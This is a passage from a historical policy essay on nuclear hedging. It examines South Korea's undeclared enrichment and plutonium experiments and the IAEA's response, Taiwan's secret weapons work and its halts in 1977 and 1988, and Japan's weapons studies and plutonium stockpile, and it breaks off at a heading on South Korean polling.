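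The laser method vaporises uranium metal and uses finely tuned light to pick out the uranium-235 atoms. About 14 KAERI scientists took part in at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. South Korea said the experiments were part of a wider project to separate the isotopes of non-nuclear elements such as gadolinium.

The laser work came to light largely because of the Additional Protocol. In December 2002 and April 2003 the IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre as a voluntary transparency measure, and South Korea refused both times. The Protocol came into force there in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre in March, but the government would not let them take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material, and still maintained that the laser programme had used no nuclear material. On 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under the Protocol,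 the government admitted that scientists had enriched uranium.

In November 1997, IAEA inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. When they asked South Korea about this in December 1999, it did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. Further samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment on 31 March 2004, before its first declaration under the Protocol. The IAEA asked about the chemical enrichment because of published sources, and inspectors uncovered some of the uranium metal production that the August declaration had left out.

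### Why the Board did not go to the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, considered the report on 26 November 2004. According to the chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), the Board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had corrected its records and cooperated actively. The Board asked ElBaradei to report again "as appropriate" and took no further action.

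The Board did not explain why it did not report South Korea to the Security Council, but its wording suggests the reason was that it had not found "non-compliance", the finding that leads to a report under the IAEA's statute. ElBaradei had described a series of failures to meet reporting obligations, and neither he nor the Board used the term.

*The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) compared this with the treatment of Iran, on which the IAEA issued a report in the same week. It argued that South Korea had committed all the same violations and had enriched uranium to a level that only an interest in weapons could explain, yet Iran faced an open-ended investigation. The comparison of reporting failures is partly fair. The claim about enrichment is weaker, because 77 per cent was the peak level in an experiment that made a fifth of a gram. The Board also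 had a reason to treat the cases differently, because Iran was building an enrichment industry. At that point, it had not referred either country to the Security Council.

### A state hedge or weak oversight

If the government ordered the experiments, South Korea was still hedging long after Chun scrapped the weapons programme. If scientists acted on their own, the experiments are evidence of latent capability and poor supervision.

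There are reasons to suspect the government. KAERI was a state institute, and its president approved the laser experiments. Scientists began irradiating the fuel for the plutonium experiment in July 1981, the same year Chun made his cuts. South Korea also gave the IAEA false information about the plutonium experiment. An official inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the fuel as still in the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea reported that it had discarded the fuel unused.

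Yet Chun had little to gain from such an order. He had just given up Park's programme to win American support, and would have risked that support for less than a gram of plutonium. The scientists had more obvious motives. South Korea said they acted out of curiosity, and they may also have wanted to keep up their skills while their institute was shrinking. Weak control of the country's research agencies was also an old problem. In 1978 the CIA had described them as "operating essentially as unguided rockets".

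The experiments do not look much like a coordinated programme. The plutonium and laser experiments were 18 years apart and used unrelated methods, and neither led to a pilot plant. The IAEA reported no military involvement. South Korea said that no operating records or technical reports from the plutonium experiment remained. A government that wanted to preserve a weapons option would have had good reason to keep the results, although the lack of records would also have helped anyone with something to hide.

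Weak oversight is the more likely explanation for the laser work of 2000. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the work until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount of material. This matches the government's statement that it discovered the experiments that month, though the report may rest on the same official account. The plutonium experiment is harder to judge because it came so soon after the weapons programme and the records are missing.

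Weak oversight does not fully explain how officials behaved after the IAEA began asking questions. They did not acknowledge the plutonium for more than four years and twice turned inspectors away from the laser centre. Some may have known what had happened, or preferred not to find out. But they could have been hiding an embarrassing breach of the rules without any plan to preserve a weapons option, so the concealment is only modest evidence of hedging.

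### What the small quantities show

The 200 mg of enriched uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The plutonium in the irradiated fuel was less than one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the scientists extracted only a fraction of it. This was far too little material to make a weapon, and the experiments did not measurably shorten South Korea's breakout time.

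The quantities are much less informative about purpose, because scientists can learn whether a method works from milligrams of material. KAERI's staff found that their lasers could enrich some uranium to 77 per cent. The IAEA judged the plutonium equipment "rudimentary" but capable of recovering small amounts of pure plutonium. Neither result shows that South Korea could have built a working plant, which would have required years of engineering and a supply of uranium or used fuel that inspectors were not monitoring.

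Some of the figures also depend on South Korea's own account. The IAEA found the records of uranium metal production consistent with the government's declaration, but it could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had made, because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994.

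## Taiwan: secret work after the halt of 1976 and its exposure in 1988

Taiwan started preparing to build nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT and continued afterwards. China tested its first bomb in 1964. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's 2025 CNN interview with the engineer who exposed the programme, reports that President Chiang Kai-shek launched a secret seven-year project two years after the test to lay the technical groundwork for a Taiwanese bomb. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970. The United States was therefore pressing an existing member to comply when it confronted Taiwan in 1976, whereas Canada had pressed South Korea to join.

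Taiwan's NPT membership was also legally awkward because it lost its United Nations seat in 1971 and most governments came to recognise Beijing instead. In practice, the United States did most of the enforcing. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007), a collection of declassified documents, records that in December 1978 American officials were drafting a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the treaty.

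### The institute and its reactor

In 1967 the Defence Ministry proposed to acquire a reactor, a heavy water plant and a plutonium separation plant. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised Chiang on science, opposed the plan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credited Wu with persuading Chiang to drop the plan, though the institute later wrote that he had failed to slow the weapons programme. Both accounts can be true, because Taiwan later acquired much of the same equipment piece by piece.

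Most of it went to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), officially a civilian laboratory but closely tied to the military's Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology. Canada supplied the Taiwan Research Reactor, the same NRX type that South Korea also wanted. The reactor ran on natural uranium, used heavy water and was under IAEA safeguards. INER also had a small "hot laboratory", shielded for handling radioactive material, that could separate small quantities of plutonium. Taiwan lacked a plant that could do this on a larger scale.

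In November 1972, nine months after President Nixon visited Beijing, the CIA estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Its analysts thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a bomb, partly because its leaders doubted how long American support would last. They also thought Taiwan was unlikely to build or stockpile weapons after that, since doing so might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington. If they were right, Taiwan, like South Korea, was hedging before the United States applied serious pressure.

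American officials learned in October 1973 that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies. They sent a team to warn that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

### What Washington demanded

By the summer of 1976 Taiwan was negotiating for a reprocessing plant again, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards division had found signs of secret reprocessing work at INER. In September the State Department demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Taiwan's government promised in writing to stop all such activity. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise to the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, and Chiang's cabinet then published a statement renouncing nuclear weapons.

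Less than four months later, the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. An American team visited in January 1977 and concluded that much of INER's work was more relevant to explosives than to electricity. IAEA inspectors also discovered that the pond holding the reactor's used fuel had an exit port that safeguards did not cover. They had found no fuel missing, but someone could have removed fuel through the port without their knowledge.

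In March 1977 the Carter administration made much broader demands. Taiwan was to:

- place all present and future nuclear facilities under its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States;
- end fuel-cycle work that could lead to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy water production;
- suspend the reactor and send all its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid any activity that, after consultation with Washington, proved to have a use in nuclear explosives.

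The NPT permits much of what this list prohibited. Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan cancelled the reprocessing deal, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the reactor, telling most INER staff that it needed routine maintenance. The plutonium Taiwan returned was 200 grams short, a fortieth of a significant quantity. NTI, a non-proliferation organisation, notes that the missing plutonium could have been lost in processing.

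The reassurance lasted little more than a year. In the summer of 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan Institute and suspected that it was running a secret uranium enrichment programme. The institute's director, a general, had not wanted the visit and did not support the government's statements against nuclear weapons. Chiang, by then president, told Unger that the United States should take his word. He assured Washington in writing that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production and had no intention of developing a bomb. A State Department intelligence briefing from about the same time found no evidence of a weapons programme, but the American embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records.

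### What the first halt left in place

The United States let the reactor restart in 1978. The State Department note *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (22 December 1977) sets out the terms. Taiwan would ship all used fuel to a site chosen by Washington. Until then, IAEA inspectors would watch workers move the fuel into dry storage and would seal it there, leaving no more than about 50 used fuel elements in the pond. American officials would keep "unlimited access" to all nuclear facilities. If studies showed it was practicable, Taiwan would convert the reactor to uranium enriched to about 20 per cent, which produces less plutonium than natural uranium. Meanwhile, the reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years, with extensions if conversion took longer.

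The reactor's conversion took much longer. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion Spent Fuel Return Program* lists feasibility studies, a dispute in 1980 in which INER disparaged the American plan and offered its own, and a first written work plan only in June 1982. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014*, a list of declassification decisions, includes the title of a State Department paper on assistance with the conversion, dated 22 December 1987, exactly ten years after the original terms.

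Used fuel also accumulated. In an internal State Department memorandum, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, Negroponte (1986) counted about 2,000 rods in storage, with another 180 coming out of the reactor each year. He estimated that moving it all would cost around $100 million, and the two sides had agreed on funding for only part of that. At that rate of discharge, the stock equaled about eleven years of operation. Even at half the CIA's estimated rate of production, it would have held enough plutonium for about eleven weapons. IAEA seals and the lack of a separation plant kept Taiwan from using the plutonium. Negroponte considered the safeguards adequate.

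INER's staff also stayed. The United States approved nearly all of the institute's proposed research, including conceptual designs for another heavy water reactor, but it forbade chemical analysis of used fuel until both sides agreed on how to distinguish such analysis from reprocessing.

Weapon design left even less evidence for inspectors to find. Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer with an American doctorate in nuclear engineering, returned to INER in 1977 and led development of computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions. He told Cheung that the students Taiwan sent to the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work. When American experts visited INER in May 1979, they found its staff highly cooperative and apparently saw no research that worried them.

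Taiwan's reasons for wanting a weapon had grown stronger. The United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing at the start of 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. At a defence symposium that January, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons and said "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the symposium opposed him.

### A bomb within three to six months

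The fullest account of the 1980s is Albright and Stricker's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018), which draws on long interviews with Chang. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of the book, General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER in 1985 to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military believed it could hold out for no more than three to six months after a Chinese attack, so the target gave Taiwan a chance of finishing a bomb before it lost the war.

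To meet the target, Taiwan began building a secret plutonium separation plant, larger than the hot laboratory, to process fuel from the research reactor. It had decided early on not to carry out a full nuclear test, so its scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. They planned a small weapon that a fighter aircraft could carry inside a modified fuel tank. Chang also described this plan in an oral history, which Lo and Chung reported in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. The United States had stopped Taiwan from building missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to China, but it unintentionally helped with the aircraft.

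Hau's order closely fits the definition of hedging because it set a breakout time without telling anyone to build a bomb. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes a government that wanted to be able to make a weapon but had no specific intention of doing so. Narang instead classes Taiwan as a hider. The concealment and the work on delivery support his classification, and a general who wanted a bomb might have presented it as only an option to get approval. But no evidence has emerged of an order to build one. The episode also fits Korda's account of clandestine hedging.

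### Chang Hsien-yi and the second halt

Chang rose to deputy director of INER. He told Cheung that he first agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became an informant in 1984. Albright and Stricker write that he informed for six years, which would put the start around 1982. A CIA officer met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei to check intelligence, ask about new projects and have him photograph documents.

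He said he acted because he believed China's warnings that it would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and because the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had hardened his opposition to the programme. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that he also feared ambitious politicians and military "strongmen". He gave these explanations decades later, and some Taiwanese still consider him a traitor.

The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and Lee Teng-hui, a reformer, succeeded him. Albright and Stricker write that Washington used its evidence days before Chiang's death because it feared that a military strongman would take control and finish the programme. Cheung writes that the Americans pressed Lee after the death. The confrontation probably began before Chiang's death and continued after it. According to Burr, the Reagan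 administration insisted that Lee sign a new written renunciation of weapons research.

This time the United States dismantled the programme. Taiwan closed the research reactor, surrendered its heavy water and stopped work on the separation plant. The Institute reports that 50 trucks filled the plant with concrete, using most of what the island produced that day. Taiwan completed the basic steps in less than a year, though removing most of the used fuel took a few years. American officials were still arranging visits to the Chungshan Institute in October 1988.

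### How close Taiwan came

Accounts of Taiwan's progress differ widely:

| Source | How far Taiwan had got |
|---|---|
| General Hau, in 2000 | It had long been able to produce nuclear weapons |
| Albright and Stricker | It was aiming for three to six months from a decision, with the separation plant unfinished |
| Burr | It had built a hot cell but had not yet separated any plutonium in the 1980s effort |
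| Taiwan's government, in 1988 | It had no plans to produce nuclear weapons |

Hau made his claim at the launch of his diaries, according to the Taipei Times (2000). He had reason to present the programme as a success. He also recalled Chiang openly declaring Taiwan "nuclear-capable". American documents record a similar statement by Chiang before March 1977, when Taiwan had no plant that could have separated enough plutonium for a bomb. Chiang may have meant that Taiwan had the knowledge.

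It is also unclear whether Taiwan separated plutonium in the 1980s. In 2004 unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press that preliminary IAEA samples pointed to separation experiments until about 1984. According to the Taipei Times (2004), Taiwanese officials called the report misleading and described the work as older research into reactor fuel chemistry. Even if the diplomats were right, the experiments may have involved only tiny amounts.

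The separation plant is the best guide to Taiwan's real breakout time. Hau's target was plausible by the IAEA's conversion estimates if the plant was already working. But the plant was unfinished in January 1988, so Taiwan would also have needed time to complete it. Taiwan was also relying on a design it had never tested.

Albright and Stricker's book calls for some caution, because it relies heavily on Chang and their institute uses the case to argue for stricter terms with Iran and North Korea. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave it two stars out of five and thought it neglected many of the most important questions. But American documents independently support its account of the 1970s confrontations and the growing stock of used fuel.

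### Why the first halt failed and the second held

Lanoszka cites Taiwan as a state that relapsed after American pressure, which is true of the 1970s. But the second halt has now lasted more than 38 years, although China still threatens Taiwan and the United States has not restored the defence treaty. The two halts left Taiwan with very different means:

| | After 1977 | After 1988 |
|---|---|---|
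| Research reactor | Restarted within about a year | Closed permanently |
| Used fuel | About 2,000 rods in storage by 1986 | Most of it removed within a few years |
| Plutonium separation | Hot laboratory closed, larger plant later begun in secret | Plant filled with concrete |
| Leadership | Chiang Ching-kuo remained in power | Lee Teng-hui, then an elected government |

Taiwan gave way both times because it depended on the United States. If it had refused, it would have risked losing the enriched uranium for its power stations, imports for its defence industry and its closest ally. But it had also depended on American fuel and arms in 1977, so dependence alone cannot explain why the second halt lasted.

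Intelligence from insiders made more difference. American officials had good evidence in the 1970s of Taiwan's attempts to buy reprocessing technology, and the Institute maintains that Chang was not yet working for the CIA, so the agency probably had another informant. But Taiwan could answer most suspicions about INER with a civilian explanation. Albright told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. The promise of unlimited access was also of little use if inspectors did not know where to look, and Chang's information made up for that.

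Chang's evidence could expose the programme, but closing the reactor made the programme much harder to revive. After 1977 Taiwan had a working source of plutonium and needed only a way to separate it. Starting again after 1988 would have required a new reactor, fuel and separation plant, which would have given the United States years to notice.

Political change came at almost the same time, so its effect is harder to judge. Lee was less attached to the programme than the Chiangs, and Taiwan became a democracy in the 1990s, which would have made a secret military project riskier for any government. Yet Hau, who had ordered the capability to build a nuclear weapon within three to six months, became premier in 1990, and the programme did not restart. Lee may have restrained him, but Hau also no longer had a reactor to supply the plutonium.

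American and Taiwanese officials were still discussing environmental samples from the 1980s in November 2004, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Cable 04TAIPEI3675* (2004). Taiwan later promised not to enrich or reprocess. The Institute thinks that Taiwan is unlikely ever to revive the programme, because so many of its people and facilities are gone, but that it could rebuild both with several years of work.

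## Japan: studies of the weapons option and a complete fuel cycle

South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976, and Taiwan closed its hot laboratory the next year. Japan, which also relied on the United States, started up a much larger French-designed plant at Tokai in 1977. It now owns more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons. Japanese officials and their advisers have repeatedly studied the weapons option since the 1960s. Levite called Japan the most salient example of nuclear hedging, but several historians of its nuclear programme disagree.

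### The Cabinet Research Office reports

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Six weeks later the Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency serving the Japanese cabinet, had a secret report by Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, on how Japan should respond. He thought that Japan could not afford an arsenal able to counter China and the Soviet Union, and that the United States would strongly oppose one. He advised relying on American protection, but also keeping a latent ability to build weapons in case they became unavoidable. Japan could demonstrate this ability through civil nuclear power and by launching satellites on its own rockets.

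*Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018) identified 17 such reports from 1963 to 1970. Minro Shigaki, a former division head at the office, had kept copies privately. Shigaki said that the office chose its own subjects and researchers without instructions from the prime minister's staff. If so, no minister had asked Wakaizumi to design the hedge he recommended. But the office sent his report to the prime minister's staff a month before Prime Minister Eisaku Sato met President Johnson.

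In January 1968 the office began a fuller study under the political scientist Yonosuke Nagai. His group included Hidetake Kakihana, a nuclear chemist who later became a deputy head of the IAEA. In its first report, of September 1968, the group assessed whether Japan had the technology, organisation and money for an independent nuclear force, and found that the country could build a few bombs without difficulty. In its second, of January 1970, the group examined strategy, diplomacy and politics, and concluded that building the bombs would be unwise.

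Kurosaki (2017), in *Nuclear energy and nuclear-weapon potential*, compared the 1968 report with an American government study of Japan from 1965. He found that the Japanese group had not examined every feasible route to a weapon, which would be odd if it was preparing to build one. Kakihana later said that most of those involved opposed a Japanese bomb. Sato had already announced in December 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Kishi thinks the office probably wanted arguments that would win public support for this policy.

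Sato was less settled. His secretary's diary for September 1968 records that he talked privately of resigning after declaring that Japan should arm itself with nuclear weapons.

The office printed the 1970 report in its own monthly bulletin that spring, with minor changes of wording, so it was never much of a secret. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper brought the report to wider notice in November 1994.

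### The Foreign Ministry paper and the Kubo memorandum

A Foreign Ministry paper of September 1969 contains stronger evidence of hedging. Senior officials drafted it as an internal guide to overall foreign policy. They proposed that Japan should have no nuclear weapons for the time being but that, whether or not it joined the NPT, it should "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" and prevent outsiders from interfering.

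The *Mainichi Shimbun* revealed the paper in August 1994. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*, it was top secret and about 100 pages long, and a spokesman refused to discuss its contents. In *Open the files, please*, Makhijani (1995) urged Washington to block further plutonium shipments from Europe until Japan published all its nuclear policy documents. The ministry has since put the 1969 paper on its website.

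The paper explicitly links Japan's technical potential to a possible weapon, a link that the existence of the plants alone does not establish. But it was written by officials of one ministry, which did not run the nuclear programme. Albessard (2026), in *Le Japon face à l'arme nucléaire*, considers it impossible to prove that anyone at the top of government coordinated a strategy of latency.

In a 1971 memorandum, Takuya Kubo, director of the Defense Bureau at the Defense Agency (then Japan's defence ministry), saw little military use for nuclear weapons in such a small, crowded country. But he wanted Japan to be able to develop a considerable nuclear armament at any time, so that Washington would worry about proliferation and maintain its security guarantee. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff (2013) treat the memorandum as a clear statement of the hedge. It closely matches Narang's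 insurance hedging, although it records only one official's thinking.

### The Defense Agency studies

In 1970, as head of the Defense Agency, Yasuhiro Nakasone ordered his own study of whether Japan could become a nuclear power. Military experts estimated that it would take five years and cost 200 billion yen, but concluded that Japan could not develop the weapons without somewhere to test them. Nakasone disclosed the study in his 2004 memoirs. The Japan Times' *Nakasone once challenged nuke taboo* quotes him as saying he had "persistently been against" a Japanese bomb. Samuels and Schoff, however, list him among the conservative leaders who repeatedly called for one in private, so his account of his motives may be too simple.

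Members of the National Defense College studied the weapons option again in 1981, as the Soviet threat grew. In a report obtained by the Kyodo news agency, they judged that Japan could make simple atomic bombs but would need full American support to develop delivery systems, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear arsenal deemed infeasible in '81* (2004).

The most recent full study in the public record is the Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), dated 27 May of that year, shortly after the parties extended the NPT indefinitely. Three officials drafted it, from the agency's research institute, the Joint Staff Council and the agency's internal bureau. Their introduction does not mention who asked for it. They wanted to know whether Japan still needed American nuclear protection after the Cold War, and whether any nuclear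 option of its own could be appropriate. They considered three situations:

- If the alliance and the NPT survived while some neighbours leaned towards nuclear weapons, a Japanese bomb would speed up proliferation and weaken the American guarantee to no purpose.
- If the alliance broke up, the NPT collapsed and various countries went nuclear, a bomb would still be of doubtful value. Japan lives by trade and depends on a stable world.
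- In a case between these two, Japan's Asian neighbours would treat its bomb as a new source of instability, even if the United States had encouraged it.

The officials also doubted that Japan could deter a nuclear power by threatening its cities, because Japan's own population is so concentrated. They recommended that the military side say openly that Japan would not take the nuclear option, since suspicion that it might damaged relations with its neighbours. Kubo had wanted to make use of such suspicion 24 years earlier.

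The study was not public until February 2003, when government sources described it to the press. The Japan Times' *Defense Agency concluded in '95 that nuclear arms aren't worth it* (2003) reported the study's warning about the political and economic costs of nuclear arms.

Albessard notes that none of the major studies recommended a weapons programme. Their conclusions were consistent from the 1960s to the 1990s, across agencies and under different threats. But an adviser can oppose building a bomb now and still want to keep the means to build one later, as Wakaizumi did.

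### What Japan can produce

Japan enriches uranium in centrifuges at Rokkasho, in Aomori Prefecture, to make fuel for power reactors. Samuels and Schoff think Japan would be more likely to build a bomb with enriched uranium than with plutonium, although its plutonium has received much attention. Japanese researchers also worked for years on enriching uranium with lasers, but scaled down their plans in 2001 because the method was inefficient.

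Japan has had two large reprocessing plants, at Tokai and Rokkasho. It was the only state without nuclear weapons operating both enrichment and reprocessing plants when Kitamura (1996) surveyed its programme in *Japan's Plutonium Program*. Today neither reprocessing plant is producing plutonium. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists Tokai as under decommissioning and Rokkasho as under construction. The Rokkasho company originally planned to finish the plant in 1997. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) now expects completion in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, with no plutonium recovered that year.

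The stock that remains comes from earlier reprocessing at home and in Europe. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Location | Separated plutonium (tonnes) | Approximate number of significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3.8 | 470 |
| Japan: fuel fabrication plants | 3.9 | 490 |
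| Japan: reactors and research sites | 2.2 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 21.7 | 2,700 |
| France | 12.8 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **44.4** | **5,500** |

More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Europe, where Japan could not seize it in a crisis. The 9.9 tonnes at home would still be ample for any arsenal. The domestic stock rose by 1.3 tonnes during 2025 because a shipment of fuel arrived from France. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium that year.

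The material is also poorly suited to weapons. Only about two-thirds of the domestic stock is fissile plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, because it came from ordinary power reactors. Samuels and Schoff say a bomb could be made from such plutonium, but it would create new difficulties and take longer. All the plutonium in Japan is under IAEA safeguards, and in June 2026 the agency again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

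Japan has some of the other skills a weapons programme would need. Its scientists work on shock physics and the shaping of explosives, which have many civil uses, and its space agency has practised bringing rocket stages back through the atmosphere. Japan also built the M-V, a solid-fuel rocket that could carry 1.8 tonnes. Solid fuel suits missiles because crews can store it ready for launch. When the government cancelled the M-V in 2006 because of cost, some members of parliament objected that the technology might have military uses.

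Japan lacks experience in designing warheads, a place to test them and a system for commanding a nuclear force. Estimates of how long it would need to build nuclear weapons run from six months to more than ten years, partly because some analysts are considering a single bomb and others an arsenal that could survive an attack. The *Sankei Shimbun* newspaper reported that a secret 2006 study for the Japanese government estimated it would take three to five years or more to reach trial production of a small warhead. That is far longer than the few weeks the IAEA assumes it would take to turn plutonium into weapon parts.

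### The Tokai dispute and the consent of 1988

Japan's power reactors ran largely on uranium that the United States had enriched. Under the two countries' 1968 agreement, their governments had to make a joint determination before Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel. According to the French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt, whom Kurosaki cites, the clause was meant to ensure that the reprocessing plant was built to allow effective safeguards.

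President Carter took office in January 1977 wanting to stop the spread of plutonium separation, including in the United States. His administration applied the clause more broadly, invoking it to object to trial operation of the Tokai plant, which was ready to start. Japan had ratified the NPT only the year before, after the United States gave it more latitude over reprocessing, and Washington was now trying to take some of that latitude back.

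Japan and the United States compromised in September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel at Tokai over two years if it postponed a plant for turning the separated plutonium into pure plutonium oxide and studied methods that would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium. It later adopted such a method, so its reprocessing plants now store a mixed powder. A weapons programme would have to separate the plutonium again, which trained chemists could do fairly quickly.

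After 1977 Japan still needed repeated American approvals, and a new president could have withheld them. The agreement that took effect in 1988 removed most of this uncertainty by giving American consent in advance, for 30 years, to reprocessing at listed plants and to the use of the plutonium as fuel. The United States could suspend its consent if it saw a significantly greater risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. The agreement has continued since 2018, and either side can end it with six months' notice.

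Washington thus left Japan with a latent capability that it had spent years denying to South Korea and Taiwan.

### How far Japan was coerced

No known threat to Japan compares with Canada's ultimatum to South Korea in January 1975. Lanoszka finds that, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons, the Ford administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have for clear non-proliferation promises. On this view, Japan's ratification was mainly a matter of domestic politics.

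Japanese records support him. Documents published by the Wilson Center show years of argument within the government over the treaty, from before it opened for signature in 1968 until Japan ratified it in 1976. One from January 1975 notes that Japan's security had improved since it signed. Tensions between the nuclear powers had eased, Japan had normalised relations with China, and the American alliance was still in place. These were reasons to think the treaty was safe to join, and none involved punishment for staying out.

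Washington had strong means of pressure. Kurosaki argues that Japan grew more dependent on the United States as it built American-designed reactors in the 1960s, and that this made a weapons programme politically harder. Even without an explicit threat, a Japanese government that tested a bomb could have expected to lose fuel for its power stations as well as military protection. Samuels and Schoff say that Sato, who had at first favoured a Japanese bomb, changed course when he encountered Washington's firm policy and his own government's studies.

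Sato also got a promise of American nuclear protection in return. He sought it after China's nuclear test, and Johnson gave it in January 1965. Some historians suspect that Sato talked about nuclear weapons mainly to obtain that promise, which would mean that Japan was also putting pressure on the United States.

Japan's accession to the NPT therefore does not count as coerced adherence. The expected consequences of defying Washington helped keep Japan from building weapons, but that is a weaker claim and applies to most American allies. Open American pressure came in 1977, over a plant that the treaty allowed, and Japan kept the plant. Japan faced less coercion than South Korea or Taiwan but kept more latent capability, which suggests that coercion is not the main reason states keep it.

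### Hedge or energy policy

The civil case for plutonium predates the 1969 paper. In its white paper for 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission argued that Japan should not depend only on conventional reactors, because it needed a secure fuel supply and its own nuclear industry. It planned to recycle plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they consume. The oil shocks of the 1970s made this plan more attractive because Japan imported most of its energy. The government still makes this argument. Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) reports that the latest white paper linked the fuel cycle to energy security and the situation in the Middle East.

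The economics have been poor, though. Samuels and Schoff wrote in 2013 that neither breeder reactors nor plutonium recycling in ordinary reactors was working as planned. Japan had 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2011, and the stock has hardly changed in the 14 years since. The utilities expect to use about 0.7 tonnes at Takahama in the current fiscal year. At that rate the existing stock would last more than 60 years, even if Rokkasho separated no more plutonium.

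A surplus this large fits a weapons hedge poorly, even if it looks suspicious to those who assume that a state keeps uneconomic plants only for military reasons. A few hundred kilograms would be enough for dozens of bombs, and a government that wanted a ready option would be unlikely to leave most of its plutonium in Britain and France or wait almost thirty years for a reprocessing plant.

Old commitments better explain why Japan has persisted with reprocessing. Aomori accepted used fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. Under a 1998 agreement, the operator may have to remove the fuel if the project fails. The fuel held at reprocessing sites contains about 27 tonnes of plutonium, and if Rokkasho were cancelled, the utilities would need somewhere else to put the fuel. Closing the plant could cost them more in the short run than continuing, even if building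 it was a mistake.

Yet some politicians have valued the military potential. After the Fukushima accident of 2011 threatened the nuclear industry, Satoshi Morimoto, defence minister in 2012, called nuclear power the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said that Japan should keep its commercial reactors because they would let it produce a warhead quickly. These remarks may also have been meant for Washington and Beijing, and they came decades after Japan had chosen its fuel cycle.

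Scholars disagree about whether Japan is hedging partly because they define strategy differently. Samuels and Schoff think Japan has a hedging strategy because it has kept the means to build weapons, its officials know the value of those means, and it reminds the United States of them whenever the American security guarantee looks weaker. Kurosaki looked for the people who made the decisions and found that civil nuclear work had given Japan the potential to build weapons by the late 1960s, but that poorly coordinated ministries and companies had not set out to create it. Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, also rejects the hedging label but accepts that Japan could overcome the formal barriers to a bomb.

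Kurosaki's account of how the programme began is more convincing, because the energy plans came first and no cabinet decision for a weapons option has surfaced. It is less complete for later decades, when officials knew the plants could support a weapons programme and some defended them for that reason. Japan has had a large latent capability throughout. The case for deliberate hedging is much stronger for particular officials and politicians than for the government as a whole. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Japan has left inspectors no evidence of concealed plutonium work that would settle the question.

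## The nuclear debates in South Korea and Japan today, and what they show

Most South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their country to have nuclear weapons, and in 2023 their president said that it could build them. Japan's debate in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country, not whether to build its own. Neither debate is enough to show the return of an ambition that the United States suppressed in the 1970s. Speeches and polls are poor evidence of hedging unless something else supports them, because a government can tolerate talk of a bomb without preparing to build one, and may also prepare one without discussing it publicly.

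### What South Koreans tell pollsters

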